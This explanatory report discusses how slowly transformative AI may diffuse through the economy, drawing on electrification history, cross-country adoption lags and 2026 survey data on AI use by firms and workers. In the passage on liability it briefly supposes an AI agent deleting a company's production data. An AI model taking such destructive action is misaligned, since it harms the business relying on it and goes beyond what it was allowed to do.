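# Safety and governance work during slow diffusion of transformative AI into the economy

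## What is slow diffusion, and why does it bear on AI safety work?

Diffusion is the spread and deepening use of a technology across an economy, with the accompanying changes in work, organisation and law. It often takes much longer than making the technology work. AI in late 2026 is a clear example. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published for the evaluation group METR, reported that public models now manage tasks, most of them in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In the same month, about a quarter of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI at all, according to the survey figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

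The 27 hours is a time horizon at 50% reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task, measured in expert human time, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. For a firm that needs the work right nine times in ten, the figure would be much shorter. The Census figure counts even slight use of AI. As Willison (2026) recounts in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the bureau asks whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, so one employee using it to draft one advertisement is enough for a yes. Even so, three quarters of firms did not report any use.

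The delay matters for AI safety and governance because much of the work is slow. Training inspectors, drafting liability law and building a competent agency can take a decade. Slow diffusion suggests that a good deal will remain unsettled for years after very powerful AI exists, so the work could still matter even if such AI arrives first. This bears most on people who expect very powerful AI within a few years, who may otherwise conclude that the work will come too late.

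*Frontier capability* is what the most capable existing AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Transformative AI* is AI that could change the economy and society at least as much as electricity or the industrial revolution did. A *general-purpose technology* is one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions, as electricity and computing did. None of these definitions depends on how fast change happens, and a system could count as transformative while hardly anyone used it.

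### From invention to diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to economy into four stages in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *Invention* is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Innovation* is the development of products that people and businesses can use. *Adoption* is the decision of one person, team or firm to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider social process through which adoption rises.

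Factory electrification went through all four stages, as Narayanan describes in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Invention meant working out the principles of electromagnetism and the merits of alternating and direct current. Innovation had to supply the motors and appliances that run on electricity, since nobody uses it directly. Adoption came next. A factory of the time had one huge steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears, and the first owners to electrify gained little because they replaced it with an electric one and left everything else as it was. The gains came when owners realised they could send electric power to wherever a machine stood, and so could lay out the whole building around a production line. This changed how they hired and trained workers, and it required new labour laws. By Narayanan's account, this last stage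 took 40 years.

A count of electrified factories early in that period would have shown plenty of adoption even though almost nothing had changed. Narayanan places AI at a similar point, even in programming, where people adopted it early. Models are improving quickly, coding agents (products that write and run code with little supervision) have made the models' abilities usable, and programmers have moved from casual experiments to more disciplined methods. But in Narayanan's view, the software industry has barely begun to reorganise, a process he expects to take decades. He bases this forecast on an analogy with earlier technologies, and it holds unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

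### The shape of the curve

Plot the share of users against time and the result usually looks like a stretched S. Growth is slow at first, when the product is unproven and few people have seen it work. It speeds up as each new user becomes an example to others, then slows again once the holdouts are mostly those with little to gain or a great deal in their way. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic curve:

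s(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the share using the technology at time t, K is the ceiling the share approaches, r sets the speed, and t₀ is the midpoint, when the share has reached half of K and is growing fastest. The formula follows from one assumption, that the share grows at a rate of r × s × (1 − s/K). This makes new adoption proportional to both the number of existing users and the fraction of eventual users who have yet to start. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years.

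It is hard to tell from the early part of such a curve where it will end. In the Census figures that Kent Applied tabulates, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, after which the bureau reworded its question. If every firm will eventually use AI, so that K is 100%, those two points give an r of about 0.5 per year, and the curve passes half of all firms around the end of 2028 and 90% in 2033. If only half of firms ever will, r is about 0.7, growth is already close to its peak, and the curve reaches 45% by early 2030 and then flattens. Both curves fit both data points exactly, so neither is worth much as a forecast.

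A second limitation is that a curve of this kind usually counts users, so it shows only the *breadth* of use, meaning how many people or firms use a technology at all, and not the *depth*, meaning how much of their work it touches. The two can differ widely. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, while the executives themselves averaged 1.5 hours a week with it. Measures of breadth also depend on how firms are weighted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use at 18% of US firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more.

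The distinction affects whether AI appears to be spreading faster than earlier technologies did. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this compares an occasional visit to a free website with the purchase of an expensive machine. They argue that AI may well have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

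### The diffusion gap

In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defines the *diffusion gap* as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. This gap could in principle be measured. It includes the time needed to release the system, spread it through society, get past regulators, and adapt it to particular uses. Alexander thinks there is about an even chance that the gap will last less than ten years.

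By this definition, slow diffusion has probably not started. The research group Epoch AI has been giving models tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grading them by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) published the first results in October, with the leading models averaging 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including the newest, met the standard for an employee. One organisation's tasks are a small sample of knowledge work, but part of today's gap between test scores and use exists because models cannot yet do the work well enough, so slow institutions do not explain all of it.

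The definition also covers only knowledge work, so nursing, plumbing and construction could take much longer to adopt AI without affecting it. And because it averages over the economy, it doesn't show how much AI is used inside the AI companies, where there may be hardly any delay. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its main finding: capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If this is roughly right, AI can already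 be greatly changing research at the company that builds it while still being years from ordinary use in a county court.

### The argument, step by step

The case for slow safety work in a world of fast AI progress runs as follows.

1. Transformative AI may arrive soon, within a few years.
2. Its use will then spread through the economy over years or decades.
3. Some harms, and some decisions about how to handle them, come only with use.
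4. Work on those harms and decisions can therefore still pay off after the capability has arrived.

The first premise is a concession to people who think time is short. It would be false if models kept improving at tests without becoming able to do whole jobs. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this showed very little about whether it could practise law. Time horizons have a similar weakness. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so equal steps on the chart need not be equal steps in ability. But if the first premise is false, slow work has more time to produce results, which does not weaken the conclusion.

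Much more depends on the second. It would most obviously fail if capable AI handled its own adoption. Alexander notes that computers were hard to adopt because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. A sufficiently capable AI could supply all of these itself and train the staff as well. A runaway acceleration in AI research might also make it fail, by producing far stronger systems before the first ones had spread. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, warns that the Anthropic findings do not settle whether such an acceleration will happen. Davidson now thinks it clear that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderately more likely that progress would then speed up all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

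The third premise depends on where harm comes from. *Development-phase risk* is harm that can arise while a system is built, tested or used inside an AI company. *Deployment-phase risk* is harm that arises as a system spreads into ordinary use. For example, a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The premise would be false if tests before release could catch every such failure, or if the important choices were all made by default before anyone outside the companies had a say. One could also accept the premise but dispute how much it matters. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, whereas Alexander finds it plausible that a superintelligent system will exist in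 a laboratory before society trusts AI with anything dangerous, in which case the worst risks would come before deployment.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion might not follow. A catastrophe during development could leave no institutions to improve. Later AI systems might do in months the legal drafting and safety research that people now plan to spread over ten years, which would make an early start worth little. Early work could also become outdated. Narayanan concedes that nobody knows what the adaptation stage will look like, and rules for a form of work that does not exist yet are easy to get wrong.

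Safety and governance work during slow diffusion falls into four kinds. *Sector regulation* sets the terms on which a hospital, carmaker or bank may use AI, as the US Food and Drug Administration already does for medical devices. *Deployment oversight* means checking how a system behaves in real use, and correcting or withdrawing it when it fails. *Liability* law determines who pays when, for example, an AI agent deletes a company's production data. *Institutional adaptation* is change in the rules, procedures and competence of courts, agencies, professions and schools. Courts, for example, must handle more lawsuits now that AI has made them easier to file.

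## How long did earlier general-purpose technologies take to spread?

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station, the first commercial power station in the United States, began supplying customers in New York in September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. Electric power then took about half a century to spread through American factories. Economists treat this as the standard example of how slowly a general-purpose technology can spread, largely because of work by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford and Oxford.

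### Electricity in American factories

At the end of the 1880s, electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the power driving factory machinery, according to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. Census figures in Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* imply a share of 4.5% in 1899, 12% in 1904 and 25% in 1909. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give just over 50% for 1919 and nearly 80% for 1929. Electricity therefore took about 37 years from the opening of Edison's station to drive half of factory machinery.

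Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity. About 3% had electric lighting at the turn of the twentieth century, and the share reached half only in the 1920s, according to a 1990 article by David that Pethokoukis (2023) discusses in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. More than a fifth of occupied homes still had no electric light in 1940.

Narayanan notes that the first factory owners to electrify gained little because they kept a layout built for steam. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes this layout. Long iron or steel shafts ran along the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried their motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Replacing the steam engine with one big motor solved none of these problems.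 At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts.

Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of a factory's production cost per unit, so even a large cut in the fuel bill from switching to electricity would have saved little overall. In the early 1890s, steam was usually still the cheaper way to drive machines in a big plant.

Some manufacturers then divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This let them shut down one department while another kept working, and typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. General Electric, which sold electric motors and had a strong incentive to use them well, organised its plant in Schenectady, New York, this way in the early 1890s. The plant's 43 motors turned almost exactly a mile of shafting.

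The bigger gains came from *unit drive*, in which each machine has its own motor. With the shafts gone, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and run overhead cranes anywhere in the building. Factories could be single-storey and more lightly built, since they no longer had to support heavy shafting. In 1901, the Columbia professor F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers that output often rose by 20%, 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These manufacturers had already chosen electricity, so their estimates may be generous, but the reported gains were many times larger than anything an owner could save on fuel.

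Engineers understood the main benefit about twenty years before most factories got it. According to Devine, most observers by 1904 expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools. David uses the views of electrical engineers from this period as an example of "technological presbyopia", his term for seeing a technology's distant future clearly while missing the obstacles to reaching it.

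Factories were slow to electrify partly because many owners had water- or steam-powered plants that still worked, and replacing them did not pay. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Factory architects and electrical engineers also had to work out the new designs industry by industry and town by town. A few owners never adopted them, including those of a shoe factory in Maine that used an electric motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

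### The productivity surge of the 1920s

David writes in *Computer and Dynamo* that people in 1900 might well have said that dynamos were to be seen "everywhere but in the economic statistics". Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to the combined inputs of capital and labour, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades before the end of the First World War, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. David found that the surge was strongly associated with the move to separate motors for individual machines.

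The timing fits simple algebra. If a new method cuts costs by a fixed proportion, it adds most to productivity growth some time after half of production has switched. On an S-shaped curve, switching is fastest at the halfway point, and each later switch removes a slightly larger share of the remaining costs. In 1910, electricity drove about a quarter of factory machinery, so it was too early to judge the technology by its effect on productivity.

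The labour market also changed while factories were electrifying. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws then kept it from resuming. Real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than they had been ten years before. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright attribute the productivity surge to the combination of new factories and a new labour market.

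The two are hard to separate, partly because the original factory records of the US manufacturing census no longer exist. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) instead uses state reports on individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926. But the evidence for the country as a whole still consists mostly of totals for whole industries.

### Adoption lags in 166 countries

Electrification in the United States is only one case. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003 to estimate *adoption lags*, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country.

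The two economists do not look up the date of first use. They infer it from the shape of the curve that shows how much of the technology a country uses. In their model, a technology arrives as a stream of improved versions. The first few versions make a large difference, and later ones add less and less, so usage climbs steeply and then flattens. Stripped down, the equation they fit is:

log of usage = a + b·t + c·ln(t − T) + terms for national income

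Here t is the year, T is the year of adoption, and a sets how heavily a country uses the technology overall. The constants b and c are the same for every country, and Comin and Hobijn estimate them from US data. Once income is accounted for, only the logarithm bends the curve. It contributes c/5 to the slope five years after adoption but only c/50 after fifty years, so a country whose curve is still flattening quickly must have adopted the technology recently.

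This method dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first US steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the estimated lag is 25 years even in the United States.

In nearly a third of cases, the method dated a country's adoption of a technology to more than ten years before its invention. This happened because the data were too noisy to show the bend or began too long after adoption. Comin and Hobijn discarded these cases and a few imprecise ones, leaving 836 of a possible 1,278 estimates.

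Across the technologies and countries studied, the average lag between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 47 years, and the median was 35. The standard deviation was 39 years, so the average is a poor guide to any particular case. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation, and differences between countries for 18%. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented.

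*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The table gives some of its estimates. The last column leaves out the fastest and slowest tenth of countries.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Range for the middle 80% of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
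| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 | 58–171 |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21–180 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 | 26–120 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4–92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16–71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6–65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11–17 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 11–19 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3–9 |

The internet is the fastest case, but its measured lag is probably too short. Comin and Hobijn used only countries with more than ten years of data on a technology, and their data stop in 2003. A country that first went online in 1999 could not have entered their sample, so long lags for the internet were almost impossible to observe. Comin and Mestieri drew on the same data collection. The general decline in lags still seems real, because Comin and Hobijn found nearly the same trend among technologies from before 1950, which had far more time to reach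 the slower countries.

### Faster arrival, shallower use

An adoption lag measures when a technology arrives, not how much people then use it. Comin and Mestieri estimated the two separately. Later adoption shifts a country's usage curve to the right, and less intensive use shifts it down.

They found that the gap in arrival times between Western countries (a group that includes Japan) and the rest of the world narrowed, while the gap in intensity of use widened. Adoption lags shortened everywhere, but faster in non-Western countries. On their fitted trend, non-Western countries use a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones do, and a technology from 1980 only about 25% as intensively. In their model, the changes in arrival times and intensity together account for three quarters of the growth in the income gap between the two groups since 1820.

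In the six-year figure for the internet, a country could count as an adopter with very few people online. A technology can easily arrive fast but see only shallow use, as AI has in firms so far.

### How much this says about AI

Comin and Hobijn's 47 years is the average time a technology took to reach a country at all, while the nearly 40 years of factory electrification is how long one leading country took to convert half of its factory power, so the two figures don't confirm each other. American firms already use AI, so the US adoption lag is over, and the international averages are little help in predicting how long those firms will take to use it for most of their work.

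The electrification figure is more relevant here, but it depends heavily on the starting date. Electricity was not ready to run a factory in 1882. Devine notes that before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower. David judges that the main technical parts of a universal supply system, able to bring power from central stations to factories, were in place only around 1902 or 1903. From then, electricity took 16 or 17 years to reach half of factory power.

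That shorter figure is the better comparison for Alexander's diffusion gap, which also starts only once the technology is good enough. For more than half of the familiar forty years, the technology was still becoming good enough. Even 1903 may be too early a start, because what factories could buy was still improving quickly. The real price of electric power fell by 1.3% a year in the decade to 1902, 6.8% a year in the next decade, and 10% a year between 1912 and 1920.

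How long computing took to spread also depends on the start date. David's comparison of computers with dynamos starts from the memory chip and the microprocessor, around 1970. Starting from the first electronic computers, in the 1940s, would add about 25 years. For AI, one could start with the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, or with a system that does not exist yet. Historians can choose the start date that best fits their account of an earlier technology because they already know how it spread.

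The sample also favors technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 technologies out of 104 because they were major and had good data from both rich and poor countries, and they assume that the 25 are representative. A technology that never caught on would be unlikely to meet those criteria, so the averages leave out the possibility that a promising technology stalls. AI is already too widely used to vanish, but its use could still remain shallow.

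There are also very few cases. A strict list of general-purpose technologies might contain only steam, electricity and computing, which is far too few to estimate a probability. David and Wright discuss a longer list that runs from the waterwheel to the laser, but they worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand".

Computing offers a second example of how deeply a technology spread. David estimated that computers provided about 0.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979 and, extending the trend of the early 1990s, somewhat under 38% by 1997. Electric motors took about 25 years to make a similar climb in factories, compared with 18 for computers. David also found that computers' share had grown at 26.4% a year, almost exactly the rate at which motors for individual machines had spread between 1899 and 1914. He warned against basing a forecast on that match,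 arguing that such matches are usually coincidences and that the path of a new technology depends on business and policy decisions nobody has yet made.

The shortening of adoption lags over time is the strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did, but it is hard to estimate from this trend how much faster. If lags kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's six years, anything invented after about 1997 would have a lag of zero. Comin and Hobijn say that the trend cannot continue forever. The trend also concerns only when technologies arrive, and Comin and Mestieri's results show that faster arrival need not bring deeper use.

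For deep use in a leading economy, the record supports a range of roughly 10 to 40 years. Electricity sets the upper end, at about 40 years from its first commercial sale. The middle of the range comes from electricity counted from when it was ready, which gives 16 or 17 years, and from computing, which had not quite reached 40% of equipment services 27 years after the microprocessor. No case here reached half in under ten years, and the lower end allows for the trend towards faster adoption. Alexander gives even odds to a diffusion gap of less than ten years, which would require AI to spread faster than either electricity or computing did. That is possible, especially if AI can help install itself.

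## How widely and how deeply were language models used by late 2026?

In the spring of 2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but it assisted with only about 6% of the hours Americans worked. Both figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a quarterly online survey of US adults. Some estimates from surveys of firms are far lower and others far higher, so the results depend heavily on who answered and what counted as use.

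### Firms in the Census survey

The Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since the autumn of 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey samples about 1.2 million nonfarm employers, split into six panels, and one panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks. Only about one firm in ten responded over the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The estimates could be far off if the firms that respond use AI more or less than the rest.

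The results form three separate series because the bureau has changed its question twice. The original question was whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In averages charted by Willison, the share of firms answering yes ranged from 3% to 5% across size classes in late 2023, and from 7% to 13% by September 2025. On November 17, 2025, the bureau widened the question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compared answers to the old and new questions in five large industries. Reported use was 47% higher under the new question in professional services and 159% higher in manufacturing. A manufacturer that used AI only to write advertisements would have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

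The third wording dates from October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write advertisements may not think of it as superintelligence, so the new answers may not be comparable with the old ones either. That leaves one consistent series of answers, covering less than eleven months.

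Over that run, the national rate rose from 17.3% to 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's tabulation. Other publications of the same data are consistent with this. Allen gives about 18% for the end of 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 19.8% for the two weeks to May 3. Willison's averages of the last six surveys before the rewording provide an indirect check for October. They are 23.3% for firms with one to four employees, 21% to 24% for the size classes between 5 and 49 employees, and 40.7% for firms with 250 or more. Weighting each class by its number of firms gives about 23% overall, as expected for a rising series that ended near 24.6%.

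Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. Between November 2025 and early 2026, the bureau added questions about 15 functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds said it only helped people with their tasks, and just 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it.

### Workers

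Workers report more use than firms do. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that the share of employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 21% in mid-2023 to 50% in February 2026. The share had reached 53% by August, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but only 32% of employees used AI a few times a week or more, and 16% used it daily.

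The Real-Time Population Survey has covered generative AI since August 2024. Each quarter, the economists who run it survey about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in an online panel, chosen to match the population on traits such as age, education and income. They ask those with jobs, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The adoption rate in Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, starts at 33.3%, dips to 31.0% in the next survey, then rises every quarter to 45.2% in May 2026.

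Use is much smaller when measured in hours. AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in spring 2026, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog. Most of the growth probably came from new users, because *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that weekly hours of AI use per user at work had stayed flat. The FRED post instead suggests that existing users are relying on AI more heavily.

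The economists also ask users how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. From those answers, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2% in spring 2026. Dividing hours saved by hours of AI use gives a saving of about 20 minutes per hour. That figure is less reliable than the others because users are guessing how long the work would have taken without AI.

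Bick and colleagues modelled their question about generative AI on one about computers in a government survey, included between 1984 and 2003, so that they could compare the two technologies. Counting from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer, and it is ahead only when use at home is included. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons leave out how much people use each technology, and matching the questions doesn't resolve this. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. If most people with a computer at work in the 1980s used it every day, which seems likely given what computers cost, generative AI may well be behind in how much its users use it.

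### Executives and company spending

The highest figures come from executives. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, working with central banks to get busy executives to respond. Most respondents were chief executives or senior finance managers. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is about 4% of a 40-hour week and not far from the 6% of hours in the worker survey. Although 69% of firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not changed sales per employee over the previous three years.

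About 75% of the executives expected their firm to be using AI within three years, six points above the current rate. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over that time. If they are right, most of the gain will have to come from firms that already use AI.

Payment records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and finance software, counts a business as an AI user if it paid for any AI product or service during the month. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* put the share at 45% in November 2025. It was 50.6% in April 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), and 55.9% in September, according to Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all are Ramp's customers, who are probably keener on new software than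 most firms, so it may overstate adoption among businesses generally. It could also miss some AI users, because payments don't capture free tools or AI features inside other software, as the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes.

A few firms account for much of the spending on AI. In July 2026, the top 1% spent a median of $7,400 per employee, more than 600 times what the typical company spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical company therefore spent at most about $12 per employee that month.

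Spending is also a poor guide to the growth of use when prices are falling. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top group's spending per employee fell 9.7% in August, perhaps partly because engineers were on holiday. But the effective price of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, had fallen 41% since March, so a firm with a flat budget could buy about 70% more tokens. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian 2026) reports that total spending then reached a new peak in October, up 1.65% from September.

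People still direct most of this work. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) shows that businesses' token use drops sharply at weekends, as ordinary company card spending does, and reasons that it would be fairly even through the week if agents were working around the clock. This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running unattended for days, but weaker evidence about agents that someone starts on a weekday morning and that finish by the evening.

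### Why estimates for late 2025 run from 18% to 78%

| Measure | Who it covers | What counts as use | Around the end of 2025 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US employers, each firm counting equally | Any use in the last two weeks | 18% | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers aged 18–64 | Using generative AI for the job | 41% | 45% (May 2026) |
| Ramp index | Ramp's business customers | A payment for AI in the month | 45% | 55.9% (September 2026) |
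| Gallup poll | US employees | Use at work a few times a year | 50% | 53% (August 2026) |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US firms, weighted by employees | An executive reports that the firm uses AI | 78% | Asked once |

The Survey of Business Uncertainty, the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives, is the US part of Yotzov and colleagues' project. Its 78% figure is the share of the labour force working at firms that use AI, so all 10,000 employees of a firm count towards it even if only one of them uses AI.

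Allen thinks the survey results probably differ mainly because each survey counts something different. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees, which use AI most, make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

Weighting the Census rate by employees raises it from 18% to 32%, so firm size explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census rate and the 78%. Allen's other suggested explanations have to account for most of the remaining 46. The Census question originally aimed at substantial use, and respondents may still read it that way. About one in ten of them said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Senior executives may feel some pressure to say their firm uses AI. The 78% also includes older kinds of AI, such as machine learning for data processing, and only 54% of the labour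 force worked at firms that used language models.

The worker survey is also hard to reconcile with the Census survey. If 41% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, the organisations where somebody uses it must employ at least 41% of workers, but the Census figure was 32%. Some of the difference comes from use that the person filling in the form doesn't know about or doesn't count as the firm's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that when the Census Bureau asked separately whether workers used AI in their tasks, firms with 41% of employment said yes. Even that figure would match the worker survey only if every employee of those firms used AI. Differences in who was surveyed may also contribute, since the Census survey leaves out government staff and the self-employed, and the worker survey's online panel may attract people who like new software.

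Allen recommends using the Census survey for the share of firms that use AI, the worker survey for the share of workers who do, and the executive survey for an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. Alexander's diffusion gap depends on how much work AI does. The share of hours is the closest of these measures to that, and it is far below half.

### Widespread but shallow

Bick and colleagues call workers' current use of generative AI "widespread but shallow". Nearly 14,000 workers took part in their four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026. The surveys used O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Labor Department that lists about 2,000 work activities and rates their importance to each occupation. Each respondent saw the ten most important activities for their occupation and picked the ones they did. Those who used generative AI then picked the activities it regularly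 helped them with.

In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI. In about 16% of occupations, including computer programmers, public relations specialists and chief executives, more than 70% did. Rates for individual tasks were much lower, with fewer than 3% of tasks above 50% and none reaching 70%. Reading documents for technical information had the highest rate, at 61%, while driving vehicles and collecting samples from patients were at zero. The 61% is the share of people doing the task who regularly get help from AI, and AI may do very little of the reading.

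People doing the same task differ widely in whether they use AI for it. The task explains about 11% of the variation in use, and the task and the individual worker together explain 44%. Age, sex, race and education add little. The average worker did 4.7 tasks, and users with at least six months' experience got AI help with 0.4 more tasks than newer users. People may use AI for more tasks as they learn, although the keenest people probably also started first.

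Reorganising work, which brought the large gains from factory electrification, is rarer still. In Gallup's May 2026 poll, 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Another way to measure depth is to compare use with what the models could do. Anthropic defines an occupation's *theoretical exposure* as the share of its tasks that a language model could in theory do, and its *observed exposure* as the share that the company already sees people doing with Claude. In 2026 it added *reported exposure*, based on a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated how much of their own work AI could do entirely by itself. Across occupations, reported exposure was higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure.

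The gap between theoretical and observed exposure is a poor guide to how much work AI could take over right away, because neither measure is reliable. Theoretical scores are often wrong about particular jobs. Bick and colleagues tested a widely used set that rates tasks by whether a GPT-4-level model could at least double a worker's productivity. The scores implied that 54% of receptionists would use generative AI, but only 8% did. For medical secretaries the figures were 61% and 17%, and confidential records are one likely reason for the gap. Special education teachers used it more than expected, at 71% rather than 39%. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, so individual results could be due to chance, but use was lower than expected across a whole group of clerical jobs. The scores also go out of date quickly, because the same method gives notably different scores for newer models.

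Observed exposure has a different problem, which is that it depends on chat logs. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

C = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats needed each time. Suppose two tasks take up equal amounts of work. For the first, 60% of workers use AI and need one chat. For the second, 20% use AI and need ten. The second task then produces more than three times as many chats as the first, with a third of the users.

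It is also hard to tell which task a chat belongs to, because the software that sorts chats has the text but usually not the person's occupation. A lawyer who wants help tightening a contract is drafting a legal document, but the chat looks like editing. More than 15% of chats in OpenAI's data fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task that belongs to occupations with 2.4% of workers. Bick and colleagues compared logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with their own survey, and no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4.

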